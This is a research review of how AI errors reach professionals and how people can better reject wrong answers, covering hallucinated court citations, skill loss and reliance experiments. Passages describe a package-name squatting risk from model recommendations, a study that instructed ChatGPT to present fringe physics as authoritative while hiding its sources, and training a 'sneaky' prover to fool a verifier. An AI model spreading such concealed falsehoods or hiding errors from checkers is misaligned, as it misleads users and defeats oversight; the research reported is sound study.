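Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. With a few exceptions, an allegation by the other side is not enough.

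The database cannot show whether juniors are over-represented, because it records people's role in the case, not their experience. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers for 587. Those representing themselves are mostly laypeople, who might be easier to mislead. They are also less likely than lawyers to subscribe to a legal database or have a colleague who reads their drafts.

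The closest available substitute for a breakdown by experience is one by firm size. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, about 90% in all. Many people who run their own practice have decades of experience, so these figures don't show how often junior lawyers were involved. Nor do they show that small firms are overrepresented, which would require a comparison with the large share of American lawyers who work in them. Pfefferkorn notes that one of the five lawyers who appeared in more than one case had joined the bar only in 2024.

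Juniors in larger firms would be hard to find in any such count, because a junior may do the research while a partner signs the filing, and the court then deals with the partner. Lawyer A appears in the public record, unnamed, only because the judge demanded to know how the letters had come about.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether less experienced professionals are more at risk. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a federal judge whose order had cited a nonexistent decision and declarations by fictitious people. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had drafted the order with AI. Judges' clerks are often recent graduates. But The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's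 first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the rulings, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

Such cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 filings with invented material in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though late entries may raise that figure. He told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible for the decline. That seems likely, although heavier fines and wide publicity may also have made lawyers more careful.

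### A government report and an empty software package

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a topic outside her field. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

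Rudge spotted the problem because he knew the people who write about the subject. The officials who received the report had evidently missed it. The recommendations may have survived because they did not depend on the false references. It may also be that nobody went back to test whether the analysis was sound, which would have taken far longer than removing the references.

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made code that others publish online, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The programmer normally finds out at once because the installation fails. But anyone can register the unused name, and then the installation succeeds and runs whatever code the new owner has put there.

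In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported that chatbots had repeatedly recommended a software package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist. As an experiment, he published an empty, harmless package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems. The installation instructions for a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba also included it. An attacker could have used the same name for a package that steals passwords. To a beginner, a successful installation looks like proof that the chatbot was right.

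The chatbots in that experiment are now old. Current coding tools can look up whether a package exists, but they can't as easily check whether it is the right one for the job or whether its owner is honest.

### Errors that leave no trace

A search will turn up nothing for an invented case, quotation or package, but a subtly wrong explanation contains nothing to search for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes what it takes to catch common legal errors. A free online tool can find a citation to a nonexistent case, but someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it does not support the point. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute will notice an argument that needlessly hurts the client.

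Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. The cases they cited were real, and the text read like ordinary legal writing.

Some errors that are harder to spot do reach the courts. LawDistrict, an online legal-document company, analysed 3,609 errors in American cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. This might mean that models have stopped inventing whole cases but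 still misdescribe real ones. It might also mean that lawyers have learned to check that a case exists, but not what it says.

A made-up example shows how far such figures can mislead. Suppose that a year's filings contain 100 invented citations and 300 wrong explanations of real cases. If courts notice 80% of the invented citations and 2% of the wrong explanations, their decisions will mention 80 invented citations and 6 wrong explanations. Invented citations would then make up 93% of the recorded errors but only 25% of the actual ones. If better models cut invented citations to 20 but produced as many wrong explanations as before, recorded errors would fall by about three quarters, from 86 to 22, while actual errors would fall by only a fifth, from 400 to 320.

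Litigation probably exposes more errors than most work does, because an opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes and a judge reads the result. In *Cork v Smith* there was no opponent, but the judge happened to know that part of the law and spotted the invented rule. Nobody checks in this way when a pharmacist advises a customer, or when a developer explains to a client why the company's messages are secure. A wrong explanation there may be discovered only if it harms someone and somebody else traces the harm back to it.

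The cases also don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The 376 cases that Charlotin logged for the third quarter of 2026 would be one in 27 if there were 10,000 such filings that quarter, and about one in 2,700 if there were a million. Use has clearly grown. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Since the number of cases fell during 2026 while use was probably still rising, the risk that a given AI-assisted filing contains a detectable fabrication has probably fallen. If nearly every junior uses AI, juniors could also appear in many cases even if they are no worse than their seniors at judging its answers.

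## Effects on skill, training and shared knowledge

A trainee pharmacist who cannot judge an explanation of a drug interaction today may be able to in five years, if she learns enough pharmacology. A chatbot could help her learn by explaining things whenever she asks. It could also hinder her learning, even if every answer is right, by doing the work she would have learned from.

### Programmers learning a new package

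Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 software developers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python package for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each developer got a short explanation of the relevant Trio concepts and some starter code, and had to write two features. One of two groups worked without AI, as a comparison. The other had an assistant next to their code that could write a correct solution on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

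The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, which they took without AI, and the others averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The gap was largest for questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill a developer needs to check a model's work. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

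The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did. Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives the size of each group.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
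| Had it find their errors or verify their code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

Half of these 24 people did about as well as the developers without AI, and the rest did far worse. All the better-scoring groups asked for explanations, so explanations may well help people learn. The seven people who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, yet they were faster than every group except the one that handed the whole task to the AI.

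But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and the groups were very small. The researchers also did not plant errors in the explanations. If an explanation of Trio had been wrong, developers writing their own code might have found out when their code failed, while those who read the explanation beside working code would have had less reason to doubt it.

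The quiz came minutes after the task, so the study doesn't show what participants knew a month later. Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people build elite skills, found that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI help, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the change. Anthropic expects current coding tools, which carry out whole tasks on their own, to affect learning more than the chat assistant in the experiment did. That seems likely, because these tools leave the developer less to do.

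### A plain and a guarded tutor in school mathematics

Good work during practice can hide poor learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils. The trial took place in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*. The pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions and later took an exam without AI. Some practised without AI, some with a plain tutor that worked like ChatGPT, and some with a guarded tutor that gave hints and withheld answers. Both tutors used GPT-4.

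| Tutor | Practice, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded | 127% better | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both tutors were very successful. The pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the researchers' business school. A manager who judges a trainee by her finished work could likewise overestimate how much she has learned.

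Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used the plain tutor as a crutch, getting answers from it instead of working them out. However, PsyPost also reports that the plain tutor was right only 51% of the time. Some pupils may have learned wrong methods from it, and the exam results alone cannot separate that from the effect of skipped practice. A current model would make very few errors in school mathematics, so pupils would rarely learn wrong methods from it. But they might practise even less, because copied answers would almost always be right.

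AI help does not always reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Like the guarded tutor, the ChatGPT hints left some of the work to the learner. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

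It is unclear how far results from older models apply now. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggests that how students use a model may matter more than which model they use, but those two models are now years out of date.

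### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

People who already have a skill might lose it if they stop using it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen but don't explain them, so this is evidence about relying on AI in general.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they were using AI on some days and not on others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648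 patients examined without it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0089), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed it.

But something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of them had come for the examination.

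Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it. Alternatively, busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas may have lowered detection throughout the second period. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the fall in detection. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, though the high starting rate may have been partly luck.

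Statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. The study had no comparison clinics without AI over the same months, so it cannot show whether detection would have fallen anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that medical AI erodes doctors' skills and found only this study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

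| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After statistical adjustment, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse without AI at the end than at the start. But for both groups, the margin of error is wide enough to include a lasting fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 months of ordinary practice between the first and last periods, and any improvement from it could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

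The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. It is easier to correct a doctor who pays less attention because she is used to having help than one who has forgotten what to look for.

### Call centres, where beginners gained most

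The best evidence that AI can help beginners at work comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a company that gradually gave its support agents a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues per hour. The paper's later version covers 5,172 agents and reports an average gain of 15%. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but slightly worse.

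Some of the improvement seems to have lasted. When the assistant failed unexpectedly, agents who had been using it still resolved more issues than before they got it. The researchers think newer agents had learned the best agents' habits through the assistant. Budzyń and colleagues also looked at how people perform when the AI is off, but found the opposite.

Support agents find out quickly whether a suggestion worked, because the customer is still in the chat. The agents in the study also got plenty of practice, handling about three million chats, or roughly 580 each. Suppose one suggestion in 20 is wrong. An agent who handles 20 chats a day will meet a wrong one about once a day and will usually find out that it was wrong, so the agent can learn when to distrust the assistant. A developer who adds encryption to two products a year, with the same error rate, will get one wrong about every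 ten years and may never find out, which is too little feedback to learn from.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer support at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Fewer beginners now, fewer people to check later

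If employers use AI for the work that beginners used to do, a profession may eventually run short of people who can check that work. The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Employers hire fewer beginners in jobs that AI can partly do (observed in some data).
2. AI is the reason (disputed).
3. Fewer people gain enough experience to check difficult work (conjectured).
4. More errors get through (conjectured).

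The best-known evidence for the first step is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in the same way.

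The timing fits AI, but also other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study adjusted for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company short of money may cut its junior jobs first. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market.

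There is theory but little data on the third step. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a model by Ide in which automating entry-level tasks reduces long-term growth because novices no longer learn unwritten knowledge from experts.

A shortage would take a long time to appear. In an invented example, a profession takes in 1,000 people a year and each works for 40 years, so 30,000 members have at least ten years' experience. If it starts taking in 13% fewer people, it will still have 30,000 experienced members after ten years and 28,700 after 20, a drop of only 4%. But if half of the new recruits also learn too little to check difficult work, the number of experienced members who can check it falls to 24,350 after 20 years, a drop of 19%. In this example, poor training does much more damage than reduced hiring.

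Both problems will matter less if AI systems become good at checking one another, or if beginners learn faster with AI, as the support agents apparently did. Nobody knows yet whether that will hold for work where errors take years to show up.

### A model of declining shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe how AI could harm society by giving people accurate advice. In their mathematical model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a class of drugs works, and knowledge of the case, such as what this patient takes. People who work on a case learn something about both, and the general knowledge eventually reaches everyone else. For example, a developer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online. But people put in the effort to solve their own case and ignore the benefit to others. When AI tells them what to do, they put in less effort and the community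 learns less.

Let X measure how precisely the community knows the general facts, and let C be what its members' effort adds in one period. Let D measure how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. The next period's knowledge, X′, is then given by:

1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + D

If D is 0.1 and C is 5, knowledge can stay at 5 indefinitely, since 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves C to 2.5 and nothing else changes, knowledge falls to about 3.9 and stays there. But in the model, people gain less from effort when general knowledge is poorer, so they cut their effort again and knowledge falls further.

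How far shared knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to a lower reward for effort. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort falls by more than 4%, knowledge has a tipping point below which it declines towards zero, and sufficiently accurate AI makes this collapse inevitable. In both cases, more accurate advice eventually leaves people worse off. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a possible policy that would temporarily ban AI agents and then permanently cap their accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, always help.

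The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, and criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. By 2026 that assumption is plainly untrue of cryptography, where Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI contribute general knowledge, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the other results hold unless AI can fully replace human effort.

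A third assumption, that knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge, seems too strong. A trainee who correctly tells a patient not to combine two drugs has helped the patient, even if nobody in the pharmacy can say why the combination is dangerous. If knowledge of the case had some value by itself, people would always have some reason to make an effort, and general knowledge would not disappear completely.

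Some evidence suggests that people now share less of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, the programmers' help site, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Whether programmers know less as a result is conjecture. They may be having the same discussions in private chats and company documents, and the site may have already answered some of the missing questions.

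### The same mistake in many places

A pharmacist who misremembers a drug interaction usually makes that mistake alone. A model that gets it wrong could mislead thousands of pharmacists in the same week. The steps that lead to this outcome are partly established:

1. Very many people use the same few models (observed).
2. Models from different companies share some errors (observed on particular questions).
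3. Many professionals act on the same wrong answer at about the same time (conjectured).
4. They fail to notice because their colleagues got the same answer (conjectured).

Two tests give some evidence for the second step. Several models in the AICrypto test proposed the same broken pseudorandom generator, and all the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried missed the same question about a film. Both tests used difficult questions, so they don't show how often models make the same mistake in ordinary use. The third step rests mostly on reasoning. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) in response to the colonoscopy study warned that an unsupervised, biased AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale", but gave no example.

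Shared errors can be dangerous even if they are rarer than individual ones. Suppose 1,000 pharmacists face the same question, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting it wrong. About 20 will get it wrong, and the number will almost never exceed 40. Now suppose they all follow one model that gets 1% of such questions wrong and gives everyone the same answer. The average number of mistakes per question falls to 10, but on one question in 100 all 1,000 pharmacists are wrong, and asking a colleague does not help.

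In cryptography, an attacker who found one such error could use it against every product that contained it. But shared errors are easier to correct, because a developer who learns of one can fix it for everybody at once. Models also don't give everyone exactly the same answer, since the wording of a question and the random choice of words affect the reply.

### Wrong accounts in documents that others rely on

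People can also be misled by a model they never use, if its errors end up in documents they read:

1. Professionals put false statements from a model into their documents (observed in court filings and in Deloitte's report to the Australian government).
2. Models find false statements on the web and repeat them (observed, as with Google's summary about bees that power computers).
3. A reader who looks for an independent source finds a document that came from a model (conjectured).
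4. The false account becomes accepted (conjectured).

The third step would be especially harmful because it would make checking less reliable. A trainee who looked up a claim about an enzyme and found it on two websites would reasonably think she had confirmed it, even if both sites had copied it from a chatbot. Reference works with named editors are less exposed to this problem, as long as the editors check what they print.

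Kallel and El Louadi describe work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that when each new model is trained on the output of the last, the models gradually lose the rarer cases in the original data. A beginner is more likely to need help with rare cases than with common ones. The experiment does not show that commercial models are losing rare cases, since developers can choose what to train on.

Someone could also spread false accounts on purpose. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that this takes little work. They set up two versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. They told each version to treat the papers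 as authoritative, avoid comparing them with mainstream physics and give no references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and they did not have to retrain the model.

Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version averaged 1.4. The altered version correctly answered that the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, but described them as waves in a field or in the vacuum, not distortions of spacetime. On the other topic, it gave formulas linking the fine-structure constant to the golden ratio, a connection that physicists regard as coincidence.

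Collins and colleagues see no reason to think a layperson would notice anything wrong. The non-physicists among them could not tell the difference without help, but they did not test any other readers. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, and the model was almost certain to score low once it was instructed to follow fringe papers. The study shows that one person could make a convincing source of false physics in a few days, but not that anyone has done so or that people would use it.

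A smaller test in the same paper is closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked several unaltered models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models flagged the error. None flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. A student who had misunderstood a lecture could have received a polished article about an impossible event that gave no sign of her mistake.

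## Trials of remedies: what helps people reject wrong answers

A good remedy would lead the trainee pharmacist to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Making her suspicious of every answer is much easier, but when the model is usually accurate, the extra answers she rejects would mostly be right.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. One of their examples is software that decides whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers yes, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. The path is useful even if it doesn't show how the software found the answer, so on this view it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful.

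Such explanations have limits. No single path can prove that the maze has no way through, although one path can prove that it does have one. Claims that an encryption scheme is secure are hard to verify for the same reason.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In five it did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they found no case where the explanation clearly produced this result. Such a neat split is suspicious because they classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment, so later experiments are a fairer test.

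### Sources and contradictions

If the theory is right, a link to a source should help more than an explanation, because the reader can open the source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after seeing a model's answer to each one. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The ratio is again the number of wrong answers accepted divided by the number of right answers accepted, so lower is better.

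| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.16 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.06 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.93 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.96 |

Two of the ratios are above 1 because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations alone made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as the theory predicts.

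However, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. Some wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers that came without any. This habit was harmless in this experiment, where the links were real and mostly relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also increase trust when they give the answer little support. Even people who opened an accurate source still accepted most of the model's wrong answers. When the model was wrong, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them.

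The best format depends on how accurate the model is. Showing people an explanation as well as the sources raised their acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7. By these figures, people get more questions right with the explanation if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, as any good current model is. But they also accept more of its errors, which matters if an error could injure a patient.

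Self-contradiction was a more promising sign of a wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' study. It appeared in about a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Software that highlighted contradictions might therefore help people reject wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. It would help less with models whose explanations rarely contain contradictions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval removed contradictions without making the answers more accurate.

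Warren and colleagues (2026) made checking easier still in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment that also forms part of Sun's thesis. They showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants could use each verdict or choose to do more research, and everyone could open two documents of evidence in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third read neither.

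| What people saw besides the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.49 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.52 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 0.45 |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly. All three ratios are better than the 0.63 that Shaw and Nave achieved with money and immediate feedback, which suggests that having the evidence helped a great deal. The experiment cannot prove this, because every group had the evidence. People may also find it easier to choose "do more research" than to declare an answer wrong.

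People were less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation. In the group without one, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. In this experiment, the explanations discouraged checking, but they also saved people some reading without making their decisions measurably worse. Decisions would get worse if an explanation misreported the evidence and nobody opened it.

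### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Many chatbots display a reminder that they can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) tested such a reminder and two other remedies on about 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o with a supporting argument, and answered again. About half of the advice was wrong. One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a sentence telling them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on words the model had been unsure of. The last group saw an argument that left out the answer it supported, so they had to work that out.

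The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.85 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.73 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.64 |

All three remedies reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Both highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, though those differences could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice (p = 0.04), and this is weak evidence because it was the only significant result in 12 tests of that balance. On a second task, estimating the number of objects in a photograph, no remedy improved the balance at all. Bo and colleagues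 warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

A remedy that makes people more sceptical in general gets worse as models improve. Suppose people disagree with a model on 1,000 questions and the model is right about 950 of them. If they respond as participants did in this experiment, highlighting would make them reject 9 more wrong answers but also 133 more right ones.

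A model could avoid this problem by expressing doubt only when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this, either in words or as a confidence score, and Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggested that it would help people judge how far to trust an answer. But people also respond to stated confidence when it is unrelated to correctness. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers chose claims for which the system's certainty did not predict whether it was right, yet people used 62.6% of its verdicts when it was more than 50% certain and 46.5% when it was less certain. Rathi and colleagues cite a finding that moderate expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, perhaps because they make a system seem honest.

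Expressions of doubt may be most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. A reader who rejected every doubtful answer would lose 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. Looking up the doubtful answers instead would catch most of the errors by checking only a tenth of the answers, and about 2% of the rest would be wrong. This requires that the reader be able to look up the answers and that the model's expressions of doubt be a good guide to its errors.

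### Answering first

People might resist a wrong answer better if they had to think before they saw it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. The AI misidentified this ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

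| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people pause helped them reject wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases instead of 72%. With a more accurate AI, the pause would therefore probably have lowered overall accuracy. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than simply waiting. The pauses helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the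 most.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer should work best for people who know enough to form their own. Among the doctors in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, those who gave their own diagnosis first deferred to the AI less often. A trainee who has never heard of the liver enzyme can only guess. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people largely stop saying "I don't know" once they see an AI's answer, so she might still benefit from writing it down before she opens the chatbot, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

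### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also change the answers themselves. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. The training repeats these steps:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
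2. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so it gets harder to fool.

Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every correct solution and rejecting every wrong one, even those written to deceive it. In the earlier calculation of false trust, this would mean a = 1 and b = 0.

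The researchers then gave human checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the checkers judged them less accurately. When training also included the verifier, the checkers judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. The main results combine right and wrong solutions, so they do not show whether the checkers caught more errors or recognised more right answers.

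The checkers also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose errors became subtler, though this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged flaws. If it holds, the same training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, but a developer would presumably release only the helpful version.

The bigger drawback is a loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. The checkable model therefore made twice as many errors, and few readers are good enough at catching errors to make up for that. Kim and Lee avoid the loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping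 the same answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. But the models were small and old, and no people tried to check the translated solutions.

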